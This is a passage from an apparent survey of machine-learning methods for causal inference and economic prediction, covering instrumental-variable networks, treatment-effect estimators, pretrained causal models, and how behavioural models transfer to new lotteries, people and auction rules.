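### Correcting the first stage

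Penalties on large weights can make a first-stage network understate how strongly fares respond to fuel costs. If the network predicts an average fare of 0.9z instead of z, the second stage fits 0.9bz to average sales of −2z and estimates b as −2.22 instead of −2.

*Learning Decision Policies with Instrumental Variables through Double Machine Learning* (Shao, Soleymani et al., 2024) introduces DML-IV, a method designed to reduce such errors. It adapts double machine learning, a framework for keeping errors in preliminary predictions out of a final estimate. An extra network predicts average sales, s, from the observed features and the instrument. The second stage then minimises the squared difference between s and the average of h, whereas Deep IV uses actual sales instead of s. The paper proves that small errors in the preliminary predictions barely change this loss at the true function,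 a property known as Neyman orthogonality. DML-IV also trains the preliminary networks on different data from the second stage, so that their overfitting doesn't carry over.

But the proof concerns the value of the loss, while the bias depends on the function that minimises it. In the example, if s is exactly right, DML-IV also has to match −2z with 0.9bz, so it again estimates b as −2.22. If the penalties shrink s by 10% as well, the two errors cancel out and DML-IV gives the right answer. So DML-IV may reduce the bias in practice, but its orthogonality doesn't guarantee this.

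Shao and colleagues also derive a fast convergence rate, with errors shrinking in proportion to 1/√N. Their formula for the remaining error divides by the slope of the average loss at the true function. That slope is zero because the loss is at its minimum there, so this guarantee is doubtful too. The experiments are better evidence for the method, which had the lowest error on both versions of the airline benchmark in the researchers' own tests.

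### Separating features by their role

The image version of that benchmark uses handwritten digits to represent customer types. Most of the differences between pictures, such as the slant of the writing, are unrelated to fares or sales. BGM-IV, from Luo and colleagues, summarises the observed features with a few hidden variables and divides these into four blocks.

| Block | What it affects | Ideal content in the image benchmark |
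|---|---|---|
| Shared | Fares and sales | Date |
| Outcome only | Sales | Customer type |
| Treatment only | Fares | Nothing |
| Nuisance | Neither | Style of handwriting |

During training, BGM-IV uses sales to help estimate these variables, which could let hidden demand leak into them. For prediction, it therefore re-estimates them from the observed features alone.

Deep IV averages predicted sales over possible fares, while BGM-IV averages the whole probability distribution of sales. BGM-IV can therefore give a range for new sales as well as a single estimate. With 50,000 observations on the image benchmark, its 90%, 95% and 99% intervals contained 90.7%, 93.8% and 96.8% of new outcomes, respectively.

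These intervals could be much too narrow when hidden demand is strong. The averaging treats the unexplained part of sales as independent of the fare, although conferences affect both. In the numerical example, sales are −2z + 3v, which has a variance of 9 at a given fuel cost. BGM-IV would attribute 4 of this to fares and 5 to everything else. But if the airline set the fare itself, conferences would still add 5v to sales, and this term has a variance of 25. A 95% interval based on a variance of 5 would contain only about 62% of outcomes.

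*Distributional Instrumental Variable Method* (Holovchak, Saengkyongam and colleagues, 2026) estimates the joint distribution of the treatment and the outcome, which allows hidden factors to affect both. In the example, the fare minus the fuel cost is v, so an analyst can compare flights with the same hidden demand but different fares, without working backwards from averages. The method also allows conferences to have a larger effect at some fares than at others, which Deep IV does not, but it needs stronger assumptions about how the treatment arises. The simplest version requires that a single hidden factor always pushes the fare in the same direction, and that every level of this factor can occur at every fare.

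### The image benchmark in 2026

Luo and colleagues compared BGM-IV with five other methods on the image benchmark. The table shows results for four of the six methods, with 10,000 observations and a confounding level of 0.5.

| Method | Average squared error, in hundreds | Typical error in sales |
|---|---|---|
| Deep IV | 78.5 | 89 |
| DML-IV | 63.8 | 80 |
| DFIV | 55.7 | 75 |
| BGM-IV | 17.1 | 41 |

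The 2017 Deep IV paper reported its errors on a different scale, so its figure of 0.32 is not comparable with these. BGM-IV's lead over the next-best method grew from a factor of about 1.3 at 1,000 observations to more than 3 at 10,000.

The paper that introduced BGM-IV reports this test, which used the other methods' public code and default settings. DFIV and DML-IV also came first in the papers that introduced them. Shao and colleagues found that DML-IV beat DFIV on this benchmark, but DFIV did better here, so the ranking depends partly on who runs the comparison.

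BGM-IV's results also depend heavily on how training starts. On the version without images, with 1,000 observations, removing its special starting procedure made the error about 18 times as large, which is several times the error of the best competing method. Removing the four blocks, on a version with five irrelevant features, raised the error by only about 40%.

The benchmark is also a weak test of the two difficulties that make instruments hard to use. For a given date and customer type, true sales are a straight line in the fare, so the methods don't have to recover rapid changes. The hidden demand is also small, with a standard deviation of one sale. BGM-IV's average squared error stayed between 1,712 and 1,716 at every level of confounding from 0.1 to 0.9. The DFIV paper reported similarly flat results for all the methods it tested, and concluded that each one corrects for confounding.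 A simpler explanation is that there was little confounding to correct. To test how much BGM-IV's correction matters, Luo and colleagues made the hidden error 100 times as large. Leaving out the correction then raised the squared error 3.6-fold at the strongest confounding.

The large gap between BGM-IV and Deep IV therefore probably reflects how well each method learns to recognise customer types from a limited number of pictures. That ability is useful when the observed features are complicated, but it has little to do with instruments.

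### Weak, invalid and learned instruments

A weak instrument magnifies errors even when there are only two possible fares. In the earlier example, 80% of flights cost $100 when fuel was cheap, and 30% did when it was expensive. If the analyst misjudges average sales at one of the two fuel prices by one seat, the estimated difference in sales between the fares is off by two seats. If the shares were 50% and 45%, it would be off by 20 seats. Shao and colleagues and Luo and colleagues report that their methods still outperform others in simulations with weak instruments, but every instrument in those tests was valid.

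Graham and Rotnitzky show that, under minimal assumptions, changes in the data too small to detect in any sample can move the true answer arbitrarily far, even when that answer is a single summary such as an average effect. A confidence interval that allows for such changes must have an infinite expected width. The analyst can rule out these large shifts by assuming a limit on average sales, such as the number of seats on the plane, but standard confidence intervals may still miss the true answer too often.

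That assumption can fail if the instrument is slightly invalid. Suppose fuel costs directly add 0.0001·sin(5z) to sales, which is far too little to notice. An analyst who attributes all of this to fares needs a wave of 27·sin(5p) to explain it. The number of seats limits only true sales, not the false function that solves the analyst's equation. In practice, regularisation would remove this wave, but not a smooth direct effect like that of driving costs in the earlier example.

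Some methods look for valid instruments among several candidates. ModeIV, which Hartford and others published in 2021, compares the effects estimated with different instruments and relies on those that agree. If five instruments gave slopes of −2.1, −2.0, −1.9, −0.8 and +0.6, its estimate would be near −2. Agreement is reassuring only if the instruments have different weaknesses. Crude oil prices, jet fuel prices and fuel taxes could all give the same wrong estimate, because all three can rise with the cost of driving.

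Other methods try to construct an instrument when none is available. In *Towards causal effect estimation with learned instrument representations*, Dean, Fields and colleagues (2026) give the example of doctors who differ in how readily they prescribe a treatment. If patients see doctors more or less at random, the doctor's identity could serve as an instrument. Records may not name the doctor, but the choice of tests and the wording of the notes could contain the same information.

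The ZNet model splits the observed features into a part that should act as the instrument and a part that should contain the confounders. It trains the first part to predict the treatment while keeping it unrelated to the second. To encourage exclusion, it also keeps the first part unrelated to the residual from predicting the outcome from the treatment and all the features.

This last condition is a poor check on exclusion, because an accurate prediction leaves a residual that is uncorrelated with every feature, whether or not the feature affects the outcome directly. In the numerical example, fares and fuel costs together predict sales perfectly, so the residual is zero and fuel costs pass the test even if expensive fuel makes people fly instead of drive. Dean and colleagues warn that learned instruments are not guaranteed to be valid, and advise caution even when the results look good.

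## Treatment effects when the confounders are measured

An analyst who has no valid instrument can still estimate a causal effect if the data include every confounder. In the auction example at the start, days with a reserve brought in $1.40 more on average, but comparing busy days with busy days and quiet days with quiet days showed that the reserve lowered revenue by a dollar. A small table was enough because there were only two kinds of day. With 150 measured features, almost no two days are alike, and the analyst needs a model to predict what each day would have earned under the other rule.

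### Average and individual effects

Each day has two potential outcomes, its revenue with a reserve, Y₁, and without one, Y₀. The owner only ever sees one of them. The average treatment effect is E[Y₁ − Y₀], taken over all days. The individual treatment effect for a day with features x is

τ(x) = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | x].

Despite its name, this is also an average, over all days with the same recorded features.

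Estimating either effect requires two conditions. The first, unconfoundedness, is that among cases with the same features, the treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes. The second, overlap, is that every kind of case has some chance of receiving the treatment and some of not receiving it, or 0 < P(t = 1 | x) < 1. The chance of a reserve was 80% on busy days and 20% on quiet ones, so overlap holds. If the owner had set a reserve on every busy day, the records would contain no busy days without one.

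Analysts can check the data for gaps in overlap, but no data can confirm unconfoundedness. Shalit, Johansson and Sontag (2016) say in *Estimating individual treatment effect* that analysts must use knowledge of the subject to judge whether it holds.

### One shared representation and two heads

Shalit and colleagues designed a network called TARNet. Its first layers turn a case's features into a list of numbers, the representation Φ(x). Two separate sets of layers, called heads, use this to predict the outcome, one with the treatment and one without. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect. Each training example adjusts the shared layers and only the head that matches whether the case was treated. The heads are separate because the treatment's influence can get lost when it is one of many inputs to a single network.

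TARNet can still be unreliable where one group is thin. If mostly rich patients received a drug, the treated head has few poor patients to learn from. Counterfactual regression, or CFR, therefore adds a penalty that makes the treated and untreated groups look alike in the representation. Apart from a penalty on complexity, training minimises

(1/n)·Σ wᵢ·L(h(Φ(xᵢ), tᵢ), yᵢ) + α·distance(treated, untreated).

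L is the prediction loss, h stands for the heads, and the weights wᵢ give both groups equal influence. One version uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one group's representations would have to move to match the other's. TARNet is the same network with α = 0. Shalit and colleagues proved an upper limit on the error in individual effects. The limit depends on the prediction errors of the two heads and a multiple of the distance between the groups' representations, which is why training reduces both.

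The penalty can also remove information needed for the estimate. Confounders differ between the groups by definition, so the network can make the groups look alike by discarding them. Suppose revenue in the auction example always equals the averages, and the representation either keeps demand (1 for busy, 0 for quiet) or drops it.

| Representation | Prediction loss | Distance between groups | Estimated effect |
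|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps demand | 0 | 0.6 | −$1.00 |
| Drops demand | 2.56 | 0 | +$1.40 |

If α is above about 4.3, dropping demand gives the lower total, and the full confounding bias returns. The network drops weaker confounders at lower values of α. If a busy day added only $1.90 to revenue instead of $4, the network would drop demand even at α = 1, and the reserve would appear to raise revenue by 14 cents.

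The proof rules this out by assuming that the representation is one-to-one, so that the original features can be recovered from it, but the training objective doesn't enforce this. Dropping a feature is harmless if it affects the treatment but not the outcome, for example if the owner just liked setting reserves on Mondays. The analyst can't tell from the size of the penalty which kind of feature the representation has dropped. Shalit and colleagues left open the theory of how to choose α.

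They tested the method on IHDP, a data set based on an American trial of home visits to infants. It has 25 real features of 747 children and their mothers. Its creator removed a non-random part of the treated group, to make the treated and untreated groups differ, and simulated the outcomes so that the true effects are known. The table shows average errors for new cases over 1,000 sets of simulated outcomes.

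| Method | Error in individual effects | Error in the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Separate linear regressions for each group | 2.5 | 0.31 |
| Bayesian regression trees | 2.3 | 0.34 |
| Causal forest | 3.8 | 0.40 |
| TARNet | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| CFR with Wasserstein distance | 0.76 | 0.27 |

Most of the gain came from the network itself, and the penalty cut the remaining error in individual effects by a fifth. Linear regression estimated the average effect nearly as well.

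### Double machine learning

Researchers often want only the average effect, with a confidence interval. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, showed how to get one from flexible predictors that are themselves somewhat wrong. Their leading example assumes that

y = θt + g(x) + noise,

where θ is the effect of the treatment and g is an unknown function of the features. The analyst makes two predictions from the features alone, one of the treatment and one of the outcome. Subtracting them from the actual values leaves two residuals, and regressing the outcome residual on the treatment residual gives θ.

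In the auction example, the predicted chance of a reserve is 0.8 on busy days and 0.2 on quiet ones. Predicted revenue is $6.20 on busy days and $2.80 on quiet ones.

| Day | Reserve residual | Revenue residual |
|---|---|---|
| Busy, reserve | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Busy, no reserve | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Quiet, reserve | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Quiet, no reserve | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The slope is exactly −1, the true effect.

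Learning algorithms usually pull their predictions towards the average to avoid overfitting. The next table shows what happens if this makes them understate the difference between busy and quiet days. The simpler method in the middle column predicts only g, subtracts it from revenue and regresses the remainder on the reserve.

| Difference understated by | Simpler method | Regression of residuals |
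|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 5% | −0.88 | −0.99 |
| 10% | −0.76 | −0.96 |
| 20% | −0.52 | −0.85 |

Doubling the prediction errors doubles the bias of the simpler method but roughly quadruples the bias of the residual regression, which depends on the product of two errors. If the reserve prediction is right, the reserve residuals average zero on both busy and quiet days, so an error in the busy-day revenue prediction cancels out. The estimate is still exactly −1 with a 10% error in the revenue prediction alone, and it is −0.994 with a 10% error in the reserve prediction alone.

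The bias depends on the product of the two prediction errors, so if both errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of observations, the bias shrinks faster than n^(−1/2) and eventually becomes negligible next to sampling error. This reduces the bias from imprecise predictions, but not from a missing confounder.

Overfitting needs a separate remedy, because a network that had memorised every day's revenue would leave revenue residuals of zero, making the estimated effect zero too. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore train the predictors on one half of the data and compute the residuals on the other, then swap the halves and average the two estimates. This procedure is called cross-fitting.

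### Confidence intervals after neural estimation

It was unclear whether neural networks learn fast enough for this. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) notes that only coarse rates are available for many promising learning methods. In *Deep Neural Networks for Estimation and Inference*, Farrell, Liang and Misra (2018) derived a rate for the standard kind of deep network and proved that it is fast enough under certain conditions.

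They estimate the average outcome under treatment by averaging

μ₁(x) + (y − μ₁(x))/p(x)

over all cases, where μ₁ is the network's prediction for treated cases and p is the predicted chance of treatment. The second term applies only to cases that received the treatment. A matching formula covers the untreated. Suppose the network predicts $6.80 for busy days without a reserve, when the truth is $7. A fifth of busy days have no reserve, and on those days the error of 20 cents, divided by 0.2, adds a dollar. Spread over all busy days, that restores the missing 20 cents.

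Farrell and colleagues proved that in large samples this estimate follows a bell curve around the true effect, so a standard 95% interval contains the true effect about 95% of the time. Their result doesn't require splitting the sample. But besides unconfoundedness and overlap, it requires the unknown functions to be very smooth, with more bounded derivatives than there are continuous features. They acknowledge that this smoothness condition is stronger than necessary. The theorem also applies to the network with the lowest possible training loss, which training may not find in practice.

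They applied the method to an experiment in which an American retailer sent a catalogue to a random two-thirds of 292,657 customers. Average spending over three months was $8.16 with the catalogue and $5.60 without, a difference of $2.56. Eight networks using about 150 customer features gave estimates from $2.37 to $2.61, and every confidence interval included $2.56. They also labelled half of the customers without a catalogue as treated, and the estimated effect was close to zero (−$0.02).

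This is reassuring about the statistics, but the catalogues were mailed at random, so there was no confounding to remove. The features also added little precision, since the intervals were about 65 to 70 cents wide and a plain comparison of the two groups gives an interval about 65 cents wide. The estimates were more useful for comparing mailing policies. With one of the networks, estimated profit per customer was $2.03 if nobody received a catalogue, $2.22 if everybody did, and $2.36 if only customers who had bought something in the previous calendar year did.

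The researchers also ran simulations in which treatment depended on the features, and they report accurate coverage there too. Everyone's chance of treatment in those simulations was between about 30% and 75%, so overlap was much better than it often is in practice.

### Models pretrained on simulated problems

All of these methods require the analyst to choose, train and tune a model for each data set. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) describes an alternative that appeared in 2025. Developers simulate many artificial worlds in which they know the true effect of a treatment, and train a network to estimate that effect from ordinary records that don't include it. The network's weights then stay fixed. A user gives it a table of features, treatments and outcomes, plus the features of a new case, and gets an estimate in one pass.

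| Model | What it returns for a case | What its training data assume |
|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | A distribution for the average outcome with or without treatment | Every confounder is recorded |
| Do-PFN | A distribution for the outcome itself if someone set the treatment | The world resembles the simulated ones, some of which have hidden confounders |
| CausalFM | A distribution for the effect | Depends on the version: recorded confounders, an instrument, or a treatment that works only through a recorded intermediate step |

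In *CausalPFN*, Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025) built their network's training problems from real and synthetic tables. They took some columns as features and two others as the outcomes with and without treatment. They then set each row's chance of treatment using a random function of the recorded features alone, so unconfoundedness held in every training problem.

If the auction owner had not recorded demand, CausalPFN's estimate should approach +$1.40 as the data grow, and its reported uncertainty should shrink, because its training data included no cases where such a comparison misleads.

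Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, included hidden confounders in their simulations. If demand were missing from the data, their model would ideally give a wide range of possible effects. The width would depend on how common and how strong hidden confounders were in the simulations, and more data might never narrow it. They tested Do-PFN on six causal structures, with 100 simulated data sets each. It estimated effects more accurately than standard methods, and about as well as a method given the true structure. In the case with a hidden confounder, its uncertainty was about right. But the researchers simulated the test data in much the same way as the training data, and they acknowledge that their validation is mainly synthetic.

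A wrong built-in assumption can greatly increase a model's error. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) compares the models on problems that require different assumptions. CausalPFN's error was 0.21 when adjusting for recorded features was correct, 0.49 when the effect had to be estimated through an intermediate step, and 0.52 when it required an instrument. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), which introduced CausalFM, treats these as separate settings that each need their own training data design, so the user still has to decide which one applies.

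Causal pretraining may not be necessary even in the first setting. The lowest error there in the 2026 comparison (0.14) came from combining a recent version of TabPFN, a network pretrained for ordinary prediction from tables, with a doubly robust correction like the one Farrell and colleagues used. The results varied widely, so the ranking is tentative. *Data-informed Adaptation of Foundation Models for Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) also examines how to turn a general model of this kind into a causal estimator with few extra assumptions.

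The pretrained models also lack a guarantee like the one for ordinary networks. According to *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (2026), earlier work had shown at best that their estimates approach the truth with unlimited data, which doesn't establish that their intervals are accurate. Balazadeh and colleagues found that CausalPFN was severely overconfident on simulated problems of a kind it had not been trained on. They fixed this in their tests by widening the intervals until the intervals matched the observed outcomes. This would not help the auction owner, because observed outcomes can't reveal a hidden confounder.

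### Simulated outcomes and real experiments

Balazadeh and colleagues compared CausalPFN with twelve other methods on 310 data sets with known effects. The table shows errors in individual effects for four of the methods. Errors for the Lalonde data, which concern job training and earnings, are in thousands of dollars.

| Method | IHDP (100 sets) | ACIC 2016 (10) | Lalonde, two versions (200) | Average rank |
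|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 0.58 | 0.92 | 9.0 and 14.4 | 2.3 |
| Separate model for each group | 1.73 | 0.76 | 9.2 and 15.2 | 3.6 |
| X-learner | 3.31 | 0.60 | 12.2 and 20.3 | 7.5 |
| TARNet | 1.82 | 2.20 | 12.9 and 19.2 | 8.4 |

CausalPFN's first place depends partly on which data sets are included. Five methods beat it on ACIC 2016, which supplies only 10 of the 310 data sets. For average effects, two older methods ranked slightly higher than CausalPFN overall. TARNet's error on IHDP is about twice what its designers reported, so results also vary with the implementation and the sets of outcomes.

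A more serious problem is that all 310 data sets are partly simulated. The outcomes depend only on the recorded features and random noise, so there are no hidden confounders. The benchmarks therefore show which method estimates best when unconfoundedness holds, which is also the only case CausalPFN was trained on. IHDP is also narrow, because all its versions share the same 747 children and the same procedure for simulating outcomes. A method that happens to suit that procedure will win on hundreds of them. *Generalization Bounds and Representation Learning for Estimation of Potential Outcomes* (2020), a later paper on CFR, calls this kind of evaluation notoriously difficult and mentions randomised trials as an alternative.

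A trial doesn't reveal individual effects, but it can show whether a model ranks people correctly by effect size. If the customers with the highest predicted effects respond more to an advertisement, the model is useful for choosing whom to target. Balazadeh and colleagues scored CausalPFN this way on six tasks from five marketing trials, using samples of up to 64,000 customers. On a scale where the best method in each task gets 1, CausalPFN averaged 0.952, ahead of the X-learner at 0.944. But it came first in only one task, a campaign by the retailer Lenta. Without that task, it averages 0.942, behind the X-learner (0.978) and a single model that takes the treatment as an input (0.964). It also scored lower on the full tables, some of which have about a million rows.

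The models in these tests also learned from randomised data, so the tests can't show whether they remove confounding. Testing this requires ordinary records alongside a trial of the same treatment. Shalit and colleagues had both for job training in the United States, with 722 people from a randomised trial and 2,490 people from outside it who received no training. They fitted their models to both groups and checked the results against the trial.

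For people whose data were not used to fit the models, CFR's estimate of the average effect of job training on unemployment among those who received it was off by 9 percentage points, TARNet's by 11 and logistic regression's by 8. With standard errors of 3 to 4 points, these errors are indistinguishable. The networks did better at choosing whom to train. Using them to assign job training would have left an estimated 21% of people unemployed, compared with 23% for the simplest logistic regression, which assigned it to everyone, and 20% for a causal forest. The networks did not show the large advantage they had on IHDP, although each test set contained only about 140 people from the trial, too few to detect a modest advantage.

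## Do learned models hold up in new settings?

Most tests of the models described so far use held-out data from the same source as the training data. Regulators and companies usually want predictions for a different setting, which may have new games, new people, or new rules that people adapt to. A model that predicts well after one of these changes can still predict very badly after another.

### New choices and new people

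*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) tests how well models predict new choices and new people, using data from 44 groups of experimental subjects. For each two-prize lottery, subjects stated their certainty equivalent, the sure amount they valued as much as the lottery, such as $4 for a 50% chance of $10. The paper compares expected utility theory and prospect theory with two flexible methods, a random forest and a kernel regression that predicts from similar lotteries in the training data.

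When trained and tested on the same group, the flexible methods had lower errors in 38 of the 44 groups. The margin was small. On average, prospect theory's error was 6% higher than the random forest's, and expected utility's was 21% higher.

They then fitted each method to one group and used it to predict another. To make the results comparable, they divided each prediction error by the lowest error any method reached when fitted directly to the new group. In the middle 90% of cases, this ratio ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. Both sometimes transferred almost perfectly, but the forest's failures were much worse. If new groups resemble these 44, each range should contain the ratio for a new transfer at least 81% of the time.

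The difference came from the lotteries rather than the people. In the 30 groups from a study that offered nearly the same 27 lotteries in 30 countries, the ranges of transfer errors were indistinguishable. When all the training lotteries had the same two prizes and differed only in their probabilities, the forest's error was on average about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.4 times in the other cases.

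Andrews and colleagues explain this with an example. Suppose the training data contain only a coin toss between $10 and nothing, which people value at $3. Expected utility theory with one parameter for risk aversion can fit this, and so can a decision tree that always predicts $3. If a new group values the same coin toss at $4, both models are wrong by $1. If the lottery instead changes to one that pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11, expected utility theory predicts just under $11, while the tree still predicts $3.

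Part of this failure is specific to the flexible methods in the study. A random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can never predict more than the highest one. An analyst could instead train it to predict where the certainty equivalent lies between the two prizes. In the example, $3 is 30% of the way from $0 to $10, so the tree would predict $13 for the new lottery, still wrong, but by much less. The study did not include neural networks or games, so it is only indirect evidence about GameNet and its successors. The tests of those networks split pooled games at random, so they provide little evidence about games unlike any in the training data.

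Newer tests with language models also suggest that models generalise less well to new tasks than to new people. The agents that Manning and Horton built for the 11–20 game predicted choices in its variants, including choices by newly recruited participants. But *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) reports much less success between families of games. Its profiles describe features of people's behaviour, and a language model uses them to simulate players. No profile from another family worked as well as one built for the game in question. Predictions for a public goods game were clearly worse with a profile from the 11–20 game than with no profile.

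### Comparing errors between groups

Some common measures of error can make a failed transfer look like a success. *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models* (d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which people choose whether to cooperate or defect. A model predicts that 60% will defect, and in one group of ten people, six do. In a new group, nine of ten defect, so the prediction is off by 30 percentage points.

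| Measure of error | What it averages or adds up | Original group | New group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Probability given to actions people did not choose | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Cross-entropy | Minus the logarithm of the probability given to each choice | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Brier score | Squared distance from each person's choice | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Squared L2 error | Squared distance from the shares in the group | 0 | 0.18 |

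Only the last measure gets worse. The others improve because the new group's choices vary less and are easier to predict. The model's error also rises relative to the best achievable error, the comparison Andrews and colleagues use. The best possible Brier score is 0.48 in the original group and 0.18 in the new one, so the ratio rises from 1 to 2.

The error rate can mislead even within one group. In the original group, a model that gives defection a probability of 100% has an error rate of 0.40, lower than the 0.48 of the exactly correct prediction. With measures based on likelihood, as with Nash equilibrium earlier, a single observed choice that was given a probability of zero ruins the whole score. D'Eon and colleagues object to the usual remedy of mixing in some random choice, because it adds a parameter and no longer tests the original theory.

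D'Eon and colleagues propose five conditions for a good measure of prediction error, for example that moving every predicted probability closer to the data should reduce the loss. Of the measures in common use, only squared L2 error meets all five. It is Σ(fₐ − pₐ)², where fₐ is the predicted share for action a and pₐ is the observed share. The choice between squared L2 error and the Brier score matters less when two models are tested on the same data, because the gap between the two scores is then the same for both models. D'Eon and colleagues do not object to using other scores for training. For flexible neural networks, they consider it enough that the true distribution gets the lowest expected loss.

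Squared L2 error also depends on the number of people who play each game, so analysts need to allow for sample size when they compare transfer between a small study and a large one. If the true shares are 50% and 50%, even a perfect prediction has an expected loss of 0.17 with three people per game, compared with 0.013 with 39.

### Could the theory have fitted anything?

A theory can score well on completeness just because it is flexible, so *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* also measures its restrictiveness by fitting it to made-up data. A computer generates random patterns of behaviour that satisfy a few basic conditions, such as that people prefer a higher chance of the larger prize. For each pattern f, the analyst computes

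δ_f = (error of the theory's best fit to f) / (error of a naive prediction of f).

Restrictiveness is the average of these ratios. A theory that can fit everything scores 0, and one that never improves on the naive prediction scores 1.

Suppose a theory predicts that the same share of people, at least half, will choose action A in two different games. If the made-up shares are 80% and 60%, the theory's best prediction is 70% for both, with an average squared error of 0.01. A naive prediction of 50% has an error of 0.05, so the ratio of the theory's error to the naive error is 0.2. If the shares are 80% and 20%, the theory's best prediction is also 50%, so the ratio is 1. The theory's restrictiveness over these two patterns is the average of the two ratios, 0.6.

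The table compares restrictiveness with completeness, the share of the achievable improvement that a theory attains on real data.

| Theory | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Lotteries: prospect theory, three parameters | 95% | 0.29 |
| Lotteries: probability weighting only, two parameters | 91% | 0.49 |
| Lotteries: expected utility, one parameter | 18% | 0.81 |
| 3 × 3 games: cognitive hierarchy without errors | 44% | 0.92 |
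| 3 × 3 games: level 1 with quantal response | 73% | 0.93 |
| 3 × 3 games: cognitive hierarchy with quantal response | 73% | 0.82 |

Prospect theory's 95% is weaker evidence of a real pattern in how people play than the level-1 model's 73%, because prospect theory would also have fitted most made-up data fairly well. Restrictiveness, which measures how badly a theory fits made-up data, depends on how the analyst generates that data. Small changes to the distribution moved prospect theory's restrictiveness between 0.17 and 0.41, and it rose to 0.50 for lotteries with three prizes.

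A model's restrictiveness does not by itself explain how well it transfers. Andrews and colleagues point out that prospect theory is almost as flexible as their black boxes on two-prize lotteries, yet it transferred better. Its advantage is that the parameters fitted to one set of lotteries also determine its predictions for every other lottery.

Economists also narrow a theory by using parameter values from earlier studies. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* finds that prospect theory's formula rules out little behaviour, but the values in the literature rule out most of what the formula allows. The paper also tests how well those values predict another experiment without refitting. Parameters drawn at random from the range in the literature kept 66% of prospect theory's fitted completeness and 85% of expected utility's. They kept only 3% for disappointment aversion,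 a theory in which disappointing outcomes carry extra weight. The measure averages the errors of many draws, so disagreement among earlier studies lowers the score, as do differences between laboratories. Predicting with the average of the draws would do at least as well.

*Could It Have Fit Anything?* (Fudenberg, Gao and You, 2026) extends restrictiveness to AI systems whose possible predictions nobody can list. The method is to give the system made-up data without noise and measure how well it recovers the underlying pattern. On lotteries, a language model that predicted directly and an agent that wrote and ran code were almost equally complete, but the agent was much less restrictive. A two-parameter version of prospect theory came close to both in completeness and was substantially more restrictive. A high restrictiveness score for an AI system is ambiguous, though, because it could reflect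 either strong assumptions about human behaviour or slow learning from the examples.

The same paper simulates consumer demand and finds that a model that fits the data better may be no better at answering policy questions. More elaborate versions of a standard demand model fitted market shares better than the simplest version, but their estimates of how sales respond to prices were no more accurate.

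### When people adapt to new rules

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past data can stop holding when a government changes its policy, because people change their behaviour in response. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, applies to any rule that people consider when deciding what to do.

Suppose the website in the opening auction example sells its slot in a second-price auction. The two advertisers' values are again spread evenly between $0 and $10, and each does best by bidding their true value. A network learns to predict bids from the advertisers' characteristics and makes no errors on held-out auctions. The owner then asks what would happen if the winner paid their own bid instead.

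| Case | Bid at a value of $8 | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction | $8 | $3.33 |
| First-price auction, as predicted by the network | $8 | $6.67 |
| First-price auction, if advertisers bid 75% of their value | $6 | $5.00 |
| First-price auction in equilibrium | $4 | $3.33 |

The network was trained on only one auction format, so it predicts the same bids as before and revenue appears to double. But in equilibrium, both advertisers would halve their bids to leave themselves a profit, and revenue would stay the same. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) describes the general result, known as the revenue equivalence theorem, which predicts that both formats yield the same average revenue in standard models with independent values.

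Goke, Weintraub and colleagues (2021), in *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions*, studied websites that switched from second-price to first-price auctions in four waves between 2017 and 2020. They compared ad prices on these websites with prices on websites that had not switched. Prices initially rose by 25% to 70%. After the last three waves, the increase tended to fade over the next 30 to 60 days.

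This pattern suggests that advertisers at first lowered their bids too little and then learned. The evidence is uneven, because the fade depends on the statistical method, and one method showed no significant jump after the final switch. The data also contain only daily totals, not individual bids. But Goke and colleagues cite a study of individual bids on another platform, which found that bids for about half of the ads were still too high three months after a switch.

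The critique may not apply to small changes. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites the argument that people can take a long time to notice a modest change in policy, so past patterns remain a reasonable guide for a while. A website that raised its reserve price by a cent could probably rely on its old data, but bidders would quickly notice a switch to first-price auctions.

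### What each kind of model would need

A behavioural, an equilibrium and a causal model could each help the website's owner, but they need different information.

| Model | What it needs | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Advertisers' values, the new rules, and evidence on how people bid in such auctions | Bids soon after the switch, including mistakes |
| Equilibrium | Advertisers' values and the new rules | Bids once everyone has adapted fully |
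| Causal | Websites that switched and comparable ones that did not | The average effect of switching on revenue |

The equilibrium model is unusually easy to apply here because, if advertisers bid truthfully in second-price auctions, their past bids reveal their values. The model can then predict the long-run outcome, but not how many weeks or months it will take to reach it.

In principle, GameNet would respond to a change of rules, because new rules produce new payoffs. But it cannot represent private values. It also predicts how people play a game for the first time, so the analyst would have to add a model of learning to predict the gradual fall in prices.

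A causal model doesn't need a theory of bidding, but it can't estimate the effect of switching auction formats from records of second-price auctions alone, however many there are. The overlap condition fails because no website in the data had any chance of using the other format. Even an estimate from a real switch may not apply to the next one. Goke and colleagues report a price increase that fades only for the last three switches, so a website owner who relied on the 2017 switch might have expected higher prices to last.

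An analyst with data from many past rule changes could measure directly how well a model transfers to new ones. Andrews and colleagues note that their method works for policy changes if there are many comparable pairs of before-and-after data. Each pair tests whether a model fitted before the change predicts what happens afterwards. A single pair does not provide a guarantee about how well the model will transfer.

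### Prediction first or theory first?

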